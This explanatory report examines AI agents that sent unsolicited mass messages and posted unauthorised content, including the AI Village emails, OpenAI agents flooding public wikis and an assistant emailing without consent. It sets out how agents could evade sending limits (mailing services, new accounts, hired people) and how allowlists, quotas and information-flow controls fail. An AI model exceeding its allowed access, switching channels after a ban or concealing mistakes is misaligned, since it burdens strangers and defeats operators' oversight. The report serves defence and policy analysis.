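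Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received one of these emails on Christmas Day. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's logs to reconstruct what happened. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in public code records, then wrote and sent the message through the ordinary Gmail website. It was the 59th message in the agent's sent folder.

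Pike responded with a furious public post. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, who argued in defence that observing the agents' "proclivities" was valuable. Willison objected to studying them by imposing on strangers who had no part in the experiment, and wanted a person to review such emails before they were sent.

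A numerical limit might not have helped much. The most emails the timeline clearly shows one agent sending in a day is 31, which the small company's limit of 50 would have allowed.

### When the organisers banned unsolicited email

According to Binksmith's reply to Willison, the organisers told the agents on 26 December, the day after the email to Pike, not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith added that they should probably have done so sooner, when the agents began emailing charities. Tekofsky's November 2025 article on the charity emails mentions the instruction in a note added later. The note is undated, so readers could easily conclude that the instruction was already in place and that the agents broke it in December.

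The timeline leaves some doubt about whether the agents knew that recipients objected before Claude Opus emailed Pike. According to the timeline, Opus found complaints from two programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, at 18:10 on 25 December, about half an hour before that email. That time can't be right for van Rossum, because Opus didn't email him until 18:28, according to the logs. An agent quoted in the timeline also said the two complaints supported the organisers' "new policy", so the agents probably read them on 26 December. An AI model wrote this part of the timeline, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

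Once told to stop emailing, the agents stopped and began preparing contributions to software projects on GitHub, which could also have reached strangers through GitHub's notifications. Binksmith banned GitHub contributions and comments 37 minutes after the email ban, and the agents stopped again. They then built a web form where people could ask for help, requested approval for it, and spent the afternoon checking for a reply.

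This is a small example of agents turning to another channel when one is closed. But the first instruction covered only email, and the agents dropped the GitHub plan as soon as the organisers objected.

The agents could have tried to continue in secret. Willison realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free email account elsewhere, after first thinking that the organisers should simply have disabled the agents' existing accounts. No published report on the project describes an agent doing this after the ban.

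### How the agents reached people afterwards

The agents found other ways to reach people in February 2026, when their goal was to get a public park cleaned. They published articles and organised volunteers on GitHub, and one person offered to spread the word on Tumblr, a blogging site. Thirteen people signed up, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*. One said an article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention.

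The person who posted on Tumblr was an intermediary, but had volunteered. The other recruits came across the project and chose to respond, so this wasn't a way of sending them unsolicited email.

In April the organisers gave the agents a tool for requesting permission to contact people, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. An agent submits the message and the recipient's name, and the organisers approve the message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. Under the rules on the AI Village blog, agents don't need approval to reply to someone who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the project.

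The agents were raising money for charity that month, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents.

The need for approval may have pushed the agents towards an audience they could contact freely. Tekofsky gives a simpler explanation, that the agents had just spent a week talking to outside agents and carried on doing so. After being criticised for spamming agent platforms, they turned to promotion aimed at people. The approval tool may have discouraged email, but it did not limit how much they wrote in total.

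### OpenAI's agents on public websites

A much larger case became public on 4 September 2026, when independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left thousands of posts on public websites. The agents were working on research questions and were supposed to only read the web.

Most of the known posts were on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had been almost inactive for years. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. The activity began in May, and about 13,000 of the edits came in the week from 16 June, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The activity ended in early July.

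Researchers soon found more sites. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Other investigators gave different totals, and the reporters couldn't verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to put the number above ten. Activity on some sites was light; Fortune (2026) reported close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki over about two months.

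The agents addressed these posts to other agents, not to a mass audience. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* explains that they were sharing answers to questions that had a time limit. Few people would have seen the posts on such a quiet site. The main burden fell on the site's moderator, who at the peak was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

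OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks. It said it hadn't announced them because it considered them similar to problems it had already disclosed. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company included "spam-like activity" in the "lower-severity abuse" it was still examining. It said it had found nothing as serious as its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

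That ranking makes sense if severity means damage to computer systems, but it is less reassuring as a measure of how well the agents were controlled, because they posted for weeks on sites that OpenAI had not meant them to write to.

On 17 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour and six more incidents. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That figure includes activity other than spam, such as bypassing access restrictions, and OpenAI sends notices when it can't tell whether the information its agents saw was meant to be public. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many sites the agents spammed.

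*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one incident in which agents shared material through public websites, although their instructions limited them to local files. This incident is more relevant to evasion than the wiki posts are.

### Assistants that emailed without permission

In August 2026, testers of a personal assistant called Instinct complained that it had sent emails without their consent. It also kept reading inboxes after the testers had withdrawn its access, according to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, was testing it privately in San Francisco.

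The OECD's AI-generated summary classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident because no one had confirmed any harm. The summary doesn't give the number of emails or recipients, so the case may not have involved mass messaging. The continued access could also have come from a fault in the permissions software rather than a decision by the model to ignore the users.

An agent running a business often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders after making mistakes, according to an account that Willison quoted in May. The suppliers already dealt with the business, but the emails show that an agent can waste people's time without emailing many of them.

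### Has any agent knowingly used an intermediary to pass a limit?

No documented case appears to show an agent that knew of a limit on mass messaging and recruited an intermediary to get past it. The known cases each lack at least one part of that description:

| Case | Restriction | Did the agents know of it? | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to charities and journalists, 2025 | None on unsolicited email | There was nothing to know | None |
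| Thank-you emails, December 2025 | None until 26 December | There was nothing to know | None |
| Planned GitHub contributions, 26 December 2025 | Email at first, then GitHub too | Yes | GitHub, until the second ban |
| AI Village campaigns, 2026 | Unsolicited contact with people | Yes | Websites and a volunteer, apparently within the rules |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Limits on using the web or outside files | In at least one incident, from their instructions | Public websites, to reach other agents |
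| Instinct, August 2026 | Users' consent | Unknown | None reported |

The closest case is OpenAI's agents that used outside websites to share files, against their instructions. But those instructions weren't about mass messaging, and the agents weren't trying to reach the public.

The absence of a complete case is weak evidence that agents won't use intermediaries to evade sending limits without being told to. Most of the agents that sent bulk email could do so directly, so they had no reason to look for an intermediary. An agent with a sending limit of 50 and a list of 20,000 recipients would have a much stronger reason.

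Investigators may also have missed cases. AI Village's organisers say they don't look into much of what their agents do. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records and was still under way in October. A company whose agent used a mailing service might never notice, and if it did, it would have little reason to publicise the incident.

### Persistence or intent to evade?

The record supports two readings. The first is that agents are persistent and try another method when one fails, whether the obstacle was a rule, a fault or a slow reply. The AI Village agents' move from Reddit to email fits this reading well, because Reddit's block wasn't an instruction from the organisers and the agents had no reason to think email was forbidden. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, an article on the Hugging Face breach, reports that OpenAI itself listed persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among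 the causes.

On the second reading, at least some agents recognise a restriction and try to defeat it. OpenAI's agents kept posting on DSEwiki while the moderator was deleting their pages, and they made backup copies. This looks like resistance, though an agent that only wanted to keep the answers available might do the same. OpenAI also reported that a model in training often wrote itself notes to conceal mistakes, which is stronger evidence of intent to deceive. But those notes came from a separate incident and don't explain why other agents posted on the wiki.

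The AI Village agents' response to the December ban favours persistence as the explanation, at least for those models. They stopped when the organisers objected, and they asked permission for their next project. But the organisers could read the chat the agents worked in, and an unwatched agent might behave differently.

An experiment could distinguish persistence from evasion by varying whether the task requires the agent to break the limit. Suppose an agent may contact 50 people and has a mailing service available. If its task requires 20,000 recipients, both a persistent agent and an evasive one might use the service. If the task requires only 40, a merely persistent agent has no reason to use it. If an agent still exceeded the limit and left the mailing out of its report to the operator, its behavior would be much harder to explain as mere persistence.

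AI Village also offers researchers more than a year of transcripts, covering the months before and after the ban. Researchers could search these for new email accounts, mailing services or requests to outsiders after 26 December, and check whether the agent had mentioned the ban before it acted. A mention would show that the agent had the rule in mind, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because agents don't always write down their reasons.

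## Who is legally answerable when an intermediary does the sending?

Spam law had to deal with intermediaries long before AI agents existed. An advertiser could pay another company to email thousands of people and then truthfully say it had sent nothing. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada therefore define the regulated act to include getting somebody else to send the messages.

An AI agent can't be held legally responsible for its messages because it has no legal identity, as JURIST's commentary points out. Responsibility usually falls on its operator, here the small company, though whoever delivered the messages may share it.

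### How three countries define sending

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 places most of its duties on anyone who "initiates" a commercial email. *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), the Act's text in the United States Code, defines initiating an email as originating it, transmitting it, or procuring someone else to do either. Procuring means intentionally paying or otherwise inducing another person to send the email on one's behalf. Several people can initiate the same message, so a company that hires a sender is responsible along with that sender. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", in which an automatic process relays a message to recipients someone else chose.

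UK rules cover anyone who sends marketing by electronic mail or instigates the sending. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, interprets "instigates" broadly in *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?*. A company is likely to be instigating if it encourages, incites, incentivises or asks someone else to send its marketing.

Canada's anti-spam law, *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (Government of Canada, 2010), makes it illegal to "send or cause or permit to be sent" a commercial message without consent. A separate section forbids aiding, inducing or procuring a violation. The word "cause" is close to Miller's idea of authority, which includes effects brought about through others.

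| | United States (email) | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Anyone who sends the message, or intentionally pays or induces another person to send it | Anyone who sends or instigates it | Anyone who sends it, or causes or permits the sending |
| Prior consent | Not required | Usually required for individuals, but not for companies | Required, though some relationships imply it |
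| Messages covered | Those whose primary purpose is commercial promotion | Direct marketing, including promotion of a cause | Those with any commercial purpose |

Differences in consent rules may matter more to the small company than differences in how laws define sending. Under CAN-SPAM, its agent could email all 20,000 people if the message was honest about its source and subject, identified itself as an advertisement, and included a postal address and a working way to opt out. The agent could so exceed its operator's limit of 50 without breaking this law. In Canada, a purchase within the previous two years implies consent, so the company might have implied consent from many of its customers.

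### Asking readers to share

Suppose the agent runs a "forward to a friend" campaign by publishing an article about the company's product and asking readers to forward it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces CAN-SPAM, proposed in 2005 that urging people to forward a message could count as inducing them to do so. In *Definitions and Implementation Under the CAN-SPAM Act* (2008), it decided that such language doesn't make the seller responsible "absent more".

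A seller's liability for a forwarded email now usually depends on whether the seller offered something in return. Even a coupon or an extra entry in a prize draw is enough. Paying for website visits or referrals also counts if it leads someone to forward the seller's email. If the seller pays an affiliate for referrals and the affiliate recruits a sub-affiliate, the seller is responsible for the sub-affiliate's emails too. *A Legal Guide to PRIVACY AND DATA SECURITY 2026* (2026) still describes liability for forwarded messages in terms of incentives.

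If the agent wrote only "please share this with a colleague", the company would probably not be legally responsible in the United States for the forwarded emails. But the company would become the legal sender of each one if the agent also offered a 10% discount for forwarding the article by email. The company would then have to make sure that every forwarded email included a way to opt out and that none went to people who had already opted out. The agent could create these duties by adding one sentence to the article, without making another tool call.

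The threshold is lower in the UK, where ICO guidance treats active encouragement as instigation even when the company offers no reward. The company would then need consent from the readers' friends, which it could rarely show. It may still reward referrals if it leaves customers to decide how to tell people about the scheme. Canada's consent rule exempts messages between individuals who have a personal or family relationship, so it would not cover many emails to friends.

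Under a literal reading of the US definition, anyone who forwards an advertisement "originates" a message and would have to add an opt-out notice. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that Congress had not meant to regulate consumers who send isolated messages without being rewarded for it. That reasoning would not obviously protect the operator of an agent that automatically forwards advertisements to thousands of addresses.

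### Applying the definitions to each route

The company is most clearly responsible when its agent uses a mailing service. The company supplies the message and the addresses, so it is an initiator under CAN-SPAM, while the service can probably rely on the exemption for routine conveyance. The ICO also doesn't normally hold a bulk-email platform responsible. Using a mailing service therefore gives the company little legal protection, even though it is the easiest way to get around a counter on the agent's email tool.

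Webhooks are less straightforward because CAN-SPAM applies to messages sent to email addresses, so it doesn't cover a post to a Slack channel. Canada's law does cover instant-messaging accounts, and the ICO's *Electronic mail marketing* applies the UK rules to direct messages on social media. An automatic email about a delayed order would usually be a transactional message, which is exempt from most of CAN-SPAM's rules. If the agent filled it with advertising, the email's primary purpose could become commercial.

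Opening many accounts isn't always illegal either. CAN-SPAM bans automated registration of multiple accounts only if they send, or enable someone to send, commercial email that breaks the Act's main rules. Four hundred accounts that sent properly labelled advertisements with a working opt-out could comply. But the Act treats even an accurate sender address as misleading if someone obtained the account by false pretences. An agent that signed up under invented names could therefore make every advertisement from those accounts unlawful, which would also trigger the ban on automated registration.

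Websites may have separate claims. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes an online marketplace's lawsuit against the developer of a browser agent that allegedly used customers' accounts while passing as a human visitor. A district court ordered the developer to stop the agent and rejected the argument that users' permission to enter the site automatically extended to it. The order is on hold during an appeal.

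If the agent starts helpers or uses the company's other agents, the messages still come from the same company. A request to a stranger's agent is harder to classify. To procure an email under CAN-SPAM, someone must induce another "person", which the FTC defines to cover individuals, groups and businesses. Software doesn't fit that definition, so a court would have to decide whether the request induced the stranger who operates the agent. Even if it did, an unpaid request resembles the encouragement that the FTC doesn't count as procuring. The stranger may face more legal risk than the small company, because the stranger's agent chose the recipients and sent the emails.

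Hired people fit the definition of procuring much better, because the agent pays them to send the messages. Even the $1 that some RentAHuman tasks offered would be enough, and the workers would also count as initiators. It is uncertain whether the company paid "intentionally" if the agent hired the workers on its own initiative.

A published article isn't addressed to anyone, so these laws have little to apply to until it is emailed. The company is the sender if its blog emails the article to subscribers, but if another website republishes the article from a feed, there may be no email.

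### When the operator neither intended nor knew

CAN-SPAM's definition of procuring requires intent, but the words "originate or transmit" do not. If the agent sends advertisements through the company's own marketing account, a regulator could therefore argue that the company transmitted them, regardless of what its managers knew. The company has a stronger defence if the agent secretly pays strangers to send them.

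What a company knew also affects which remedies are available against it. The FTC can seek an order stopping certain violations, such as misleading subject lines, without proving what the company knew. A state seeking damages generally must show that the company knew of the violation or that the circumstances implied it did. An internet provider suing a company for procuring spam must prove that the company actually knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the sender was engaging or would engage in a pattern of violations.

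A state can seek damages of up to $250 per message. If all 20,000 recipients lived in one state and the emails lacked a working opt-out, the total could reach $5 million, but the Act caps damages for that kind of violation at $2 million. A court could triple the capped amount to $6 million if the company acted wilfully and knowingly, or if the agent had used automated sign-ups to send the emails. The court may also consider whether the company had reasonable procedures to prevent violations, and it might give little weight to a limit that covered only one of the agent's sending tools.

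A business can be liable for emails with false or misleading information about their source even if it did not procure them. It is liable if it should have known the emails were promoting it, expected to benefit, and took no reasonable steps to prevent them or to detect and report them. This could apply to a company that ignored signs that its agent was advertising from accounts under invented names.

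Canada puts more of the burden on the company. A business faces a penalty of up to $10 million for a violation unless it can show that it took due care to prevent it. It is also responsible for violations by an employee or agent acting within the scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and it isn't clear that a court would extend it to software. A regulator might avoid that question by arguing that the company caused or permitted the messages, but it is also unclear whether a company can "permit" something it doesn't know about.

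The operator's own limit might help its defence under general agency law, where liability depends on what authority someone had. A rule of 50 emails a day suggests that the operator never authorised a mailing to 20,000 people. But Baker McKenzie notes that a company can also be bound by apparent authority, when its conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe an agent may act for it. Giving the agent the login to a marketing account could create that impression.

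California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

Foreseeability is likely to be the harder argument. JURIST's commentary describes a new gap in responsibility, because an agent can issue an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote, reviewed or could have predicted. This reasoning seems more convincing for an agent that hires 500 strangers than for one that sends a campaign from an account its operator connected. Publicity about agents that have emailed strangers in bulk also makes it harder for an operator to claim surprise.

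California's separate anti-spam law could make a defence based on intent even harder. Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* warns that plaintiffs have brought class actions under a theory of strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Plaintiffs may sue an advertiser no matter who sent the emails, and if courts accept the theory, the advertiser's lack of intent may not protect it.

Legislators haven't settled who is legally answerable for the conduct of AI agents in general. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for unauthorised or mistaken conduct by agents as an open question about S. 5051, a US Senate bill on consumer AI agents. No court appears to have decided whether an operator is liable when its agent recruits an intermediary without being told to.

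### Calls and text messages

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts marketing calls and, according to some courts, texts. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the Act's limits on artificial and prerecorded voices cover AI-generated voices, according to 365agents' *TCPA Compliance for AI Voice Agents*.

National Mortgage News' *Could your artificial intelligence-powered voice agents break the law* reports possible payments of $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if wilful or knowing. At $500 each, 20,000 unlawful calls would cost $10 million.

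Courts disagree about whether people on the National Do Not Call Registry can sue over texts. Federal courts in Arizona and Pennsylvania held in 2026 that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers texts, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026) and Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). On 3 September, a North Carolina federal judge dismissed a similar case, finding that the right to sue did not extend to texts, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. An agent's texts could therefore expose its operator to these lawsuits in one state but not another.

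A business can be liable for calls that someone else made, which is called vicarious liability. The FCC concluded in 2013 that ordinary agency principles apply, so a seller may be liable for the calls of a telemarketer that acted with the seller's actual or apparent authority, or whose calls the seller later approved. This should cover a calling company that the small company hired, but it is less certain to cover one that its AI agent hired without permission.

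A company may not be legally answerable for a message just because it benefited from it. TCPAWorld's *TOUGH CROWD* (2026) describes a man who received three texts about health insurance, called the numbers in them and bought a Molina policy from the person who answered. He sued Molina, but a Texas federal court dismissed the case. The author, who usually sides with defendants, found the ruling surprisingly strict.

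Another plaintiff is trying to hold the technology's suppliers responsible. National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS???* (2025) describes *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a complaint against OpenAI and the messaging company Twilio over texts from the business Fresh Start Group. The article predicts "massive hurdles" for the claim against OpenAI, but says there may be a case if the company knew, or should have known, that customers were repeatedly using its products to break the law. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

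### Messages that aren't selling anything

Many messages that agents send are not advertisements. The unsolicited thank-you emails from AI Village's agents, for example, promoted no product, so CAN-SPAM's rules for commercial email would probably not apply. Those rules would probably also not apply to an agent that asks 20,000 strangers to answer a survey or warns them about an invented emergency. Other laws, such as those on defamation or privacy, may still apply to a message's content or to how the agent got the addresses.

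The UK rules are somewhat broader. As the law firm Burges Salmon explains, they treat the promotion of aims and ideals as marketing, including fundraising and political campaigning. An agent that emailed individuals to raise money for a charity could therefore break UK law with a message that CAN-SPAM's commercial rules would not cover.

A charity that advertises a product has to follow CAN-SPAM, but the FTC generally can't enforce it against non-profits. States and internet providers can sue them instead.

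## Which restrictions still work when intermediaries are available?

Spam laws cover people who get someone else to send their messages, and an operator can write its own rule the same way. The small company could tell its agent, "Do not send, or cause to be sent, messages to more than 50 people a day," instead of "Send no more than 50 emails a day." Uploading the list to a mailing service would then break the rule as clearly as sending 20,000 separate emails.

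This wording helps with an agent that would otherwise misread the limit as a rule about its email tool. It may also discourage agents from switching to another channel. When AI Village's organisers banned unsolicited email, the agents began preparing GitHub contributions, and a second ban stopped them. A rule that covered every way of contacting people might have made the second ban unnecessary.

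The operator still has to decide what "cause" includes. An agent can't control whether readers forward an article, so the rule could cover only messages that the agent requests, schedules, pays for or has good reason to expect. The operator should also specify which day a scheduled message counts towards.

An agent that intends to evade the rule already understands it, so clearer wording mainly makes its conduct easier to judge afterwards. To prevent the mailing, the operator needs technical measures that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

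### Allowing only listed destinations

An allowlist names the websites an agent may connect to or the addresses it may write to, and software blocks the rest. The small company might let its agent write only to staff and customers who wrote first, and connect only to the order system and a courier's website. The agent then couldn't reach a new mailing service, a marketplace for hired workers or a sign-up page for email accounts.

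A list of allowed websites does little to control what an agent does on each site. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES*, a security design for browser agents, that one site can contain both private data and a public place to post it. If the company allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can report bugs, the agent can also post comments that notify strangers. A list of allowed email addresses has a similar weakness, because one address may deliver to a group of 1,000 people.

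The software also has to cover every channel through which an agent can send data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a study of how information moves through agents, tracks webhook posts and cloud uploads, among other channels. An agent that can run code may be able to contact an unlisted site from a script, even if its browser can't. SPIDES always blocks tools that run unrestricted code, because software can't determine their effects in advance. An operator could instead block unlisted sites at the network level, which would cover scripts too.

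This restriction also prevents the agent from researching a question on unfamiliar websites or writing first to a new customer. Letting it read any site but submit data only to listed ones would allow more useful work. However, the agent can still send data to an unlisted site by including it in the address of a page it asks to read.

### Withholding lists, money and credentials

Most ways to reach a chosen audience require something that the operator can withhold. A new mailing service is of little use without the customer list, and an agent without money can't pay 500 workers. It is harder to stop an agent from accepting terms of service, because ticking a box requires no password. The operator would have to block sign-up pages as well as forbid the agent to use them.

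An agent needs only one address to answer a customer's email. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a database gateway that could stop it from obtaining 20,000. A person approves a task with a limit on how much data it may obtain, and the gateway counts the distinct items it releases to the task and all its subagents together. Repeated requests for the same item count only once. With a limit of 50 addresses, 400 subagents would get at most 50 different addresses between them, however they divided up their requests.

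The gateway also limits how many underlying records a task's queries may draw on, since a one-line summary can depend on millions of them. A third limit is on the number of questions, 128 by default, because an agent can deduce a hidden value from a series of yes-or-no answers. An agent could still work out a 64-bit value, about eight characters of text, in 64 questions, which might reveal part of an address but not the whole list.

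FactGate accepted only 55% of 40 test queries written by a language model, and queries through it took about 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones. The delay may not matter when an agent looks up one customer, but the rejections could stop it from producing sales reports. The allowance also resets with each approved task, so a company that approved 50 new addresses every day would release the full list in 400 days.

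An operator could also hide the addresses from the agent. SPIDES replaces confidential text with a placeholder, which the agent can pass to a tool without seeing the original text. The surrounding software checks the destination before it fills in the text, so the agent could answer a customer without having an address to copy.

Spending needs a shared limit too. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, deducts every subagent's spending from its parent's budget. A small budget limits hiring people more than it limits opening new accounts. Five dollars would hire at most five people at $1 each, but it would buy verification codes for 50 accounts at 10 cents each.

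None of these measures protects a marketing account that already contains the recipient list and has a paid plan. The company has to withhold that account's login from the agent or limit the agent to reading reports.

### Tracking where the list goes

An agent that works with customers usually has to see some of their data. Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. Mandatory access control enforces rules that the agent can't change.

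SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe, combines the two. During each task, it builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its operation is, and whether it returns personal data. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a set of rules. One rule is:

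sensitive personal data → any steps in between → email tool: block

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplace, banking, travel and chat tasks containing planted attacks. An unprotected agent carried out 39% of the attacks, while the agent protected by SEAgent carried out none. On API-Bank, a separate set of 214 harmless tasks, the average share of correct tool calls, an approximate measure of completed work, fell from 73% to 68%. The share fell from 74% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools and rose at least slightly on the other tasks.

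If the small company labelled its customer records as sensitive, the email rule would stop its agent from looking up an order and then emailing the customer about it. But the agent could apparently still upload the whole customer list to a mailing service, because the rule covers only the email tool and SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. The company would need a narrower email rule and another rule for uploads. SEAgent can support such rules because it can also check a tool's arguments, such as the recipient's domain.

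Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their permissions only when an attacker prompts them to. The rules apply regardless of the agent's motive, but the tests didn't include an agent that searched for gaps on its own.

SPIDES leaves a larger gap for such an agent. It lets an agent enter confidential data on any site, provided no untrusted content has influenced the agent. This rule stops a malicious web page from stealing the customer list, but it doesn't stop an agent that decides on its own to give the list to a mailing service. In tests with five models, SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67–86% of harmless tasks. It required an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task.

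*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as untrusted. Before a tool call runs, the software works out what data the call would read and who would receive it. In one example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A check that considered only what the agent had already read would allow this. Starting a campaign is similar, because a single call makes the mailing service read its stored list and send the messages. An operator can also connect APPA to a directory of groups, so that it checks a group's members instead of a single address.

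No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs protected by APPA. On one set of corporate tasks, agents with APPA completed 88–90%, while unprotected agents, which attackers often defeated, completed 90–92.5%. On a second set, agents with APPA completed 64–77%. These results depend on the operator describing every tool correctly, so the check would miss a campaign tool labelled as a report.

Labels also tend to spread. Once an agent has read sensitive data, the software may treat everything the agent produces afterwards as sensitive and block harmless work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in thousands of tasks without using language models. Labels spread less when a few agents held all the sensitive tools, and when agents communicated directly instead of through a coordinator. But direct communication gave the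 operator more links to monitor, and no arrangement eliminated the problem.

The small company could apply this by letting one agent handle customer records and denying access to the agents that write web pages or process invoices. Tracking the list would not stop an article or a request to a stranger's agent, because neither contains list data.

### One count for the whole company

If each agent has its own limit, a company can message more people by using more agents. A shared quota prevents this by counting recipients across all the company's agents and accounts. Microsoft already does this for email by limiting how many outside recipients each organisation can message.

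A shared quota is weaker if an agent can get another quota by opening a new organisation. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) addresses this by giving new organisations 10% of the normal quota for their first 30 days and 25% for the next 30. A new organisation with one licence can email only 1,000 outside recipients a day at first, so the agent would need 20 days instead of two to cover its list. Microsoft also cut the daily limit for trial organisations from 5,000 to 500. These restrictions also apply to honest new businesses.

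The count still excludes some mail, including messages sent through Azure Communication Services, which Microsoft recommends for bulk email. One customer, commenting on a January 2026 Microsoft announcement, complained that spammers were using that service for phishing.

An operator that runs its own count can exceed its limit if it mishandles failures. Suppose the company splits its allowance of 50 emails evenly between two subagents. The first sends its 25, but the confirmation gets lost, so the software assumes they failed and reassigns that allowance to the second subagent. The second then sends 50, for a total of 75.

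*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that, when it doesn't know whether an action happened, counts the action against the budget until reliable evidence shows whether it did. The system stayed within its budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, but some of the allowance may go unused if nobody can establish what happened. The guarantee requires every action to pass through a gateway that enforces the budget, so it wouldn't cover a mailing service outside the gateway.

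*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a broader budget that software outside the agents would track. It has six ceilings, including one on cumulative "blast radius" and one on irreversible effects. For mass messaging, blast radius could be the number of people contacted. The company would also need to reserve part of the allowance for customer support, or one agent's newsletter could prevent another from answering urgent emails.

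### Permissions that shrink when passed on

An agent that starts a subagent may give it more access than it needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes how an ordinary access token, a digital pass for using a service, can let an agent that works on projects into personnel systems unrelated to its work. With other kinds of token, the holder can limit the access a token grants before passing it on.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, use tokens that each permit one action on one resource. A subagent's token must satisfy

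*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*

where *b* is the number of calls allowed, *e* is the expiry time and *d* is how many more times an agent may pass the permission on. The symbols with a prime mark refer to the subagent. These conditions stop an agent that may look up one customer from giving a subagent access to the campaign tool.

Conditions that compare each subagent only with its parent don't by themselves cap the total, so 400 subagents could each have a limit of 50 and still satisfy them. *AIP* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same limitation in its protocol for identifying agents, where budgets are ceilings for individual tokens, not a running balance. A limit on calls also doesn't account for amplification, since a token good for one call is enough to start a campaign.

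Permissions that narrow at every step work best alongside a shared count of recipients. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a token can also restrict who receives a message, but describes this narrowing as an idea from a few early sources, not a consensus.

### Watching for repeated attempts

An agent looking for a way around a limit may try several blocked routes before it finds an open one. AgentCap uses these failures as a warning. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal action reduces it by 30%, to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. By default, the agent loses permission to write data after the second such action and all its permissions after the third.

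After one failure, an agent would need 79 normal actions to bring its trust back to 0.8. Such slow recovery could punish an honest agent that makes a few mistakes, while an evasive agent would lose no trust if its first attempt used a permitted route.

Some mailings might look suspicious only when their steps are viewed together, because exporting a list, writing a template and starting a campaign are all ordinary marketing tasks. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a second model keeps a short record of security-relevant events and judges each new action against it. In one test, the success rate of attacks spread over several tool calls fell from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent scored 94.4% on a measure of useful work.

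At that failure rate, each attempt to message 20,000 people would still reach 1,660 of them on average. Hostile users directed the attacks in this test, so an agent pursuing its own plan might be easier or harder to catch.

### Canary addresses

A canary address is one that an operator plants in a contact list only to reveal that someone has used the list. Suppose the small company includes 20 among its 20,000 addresses. If an agent writes to the whole list, it is certain to include all 20. If it picks recipients at random, the chance of including at least one is approximately

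1 − (1 − *f*)^20

where *f* is the fraction of the list it uses.

| Recipients chosen at random | Chance of including a canary |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 2,500 | 93% |
| 20,000 | 100% |

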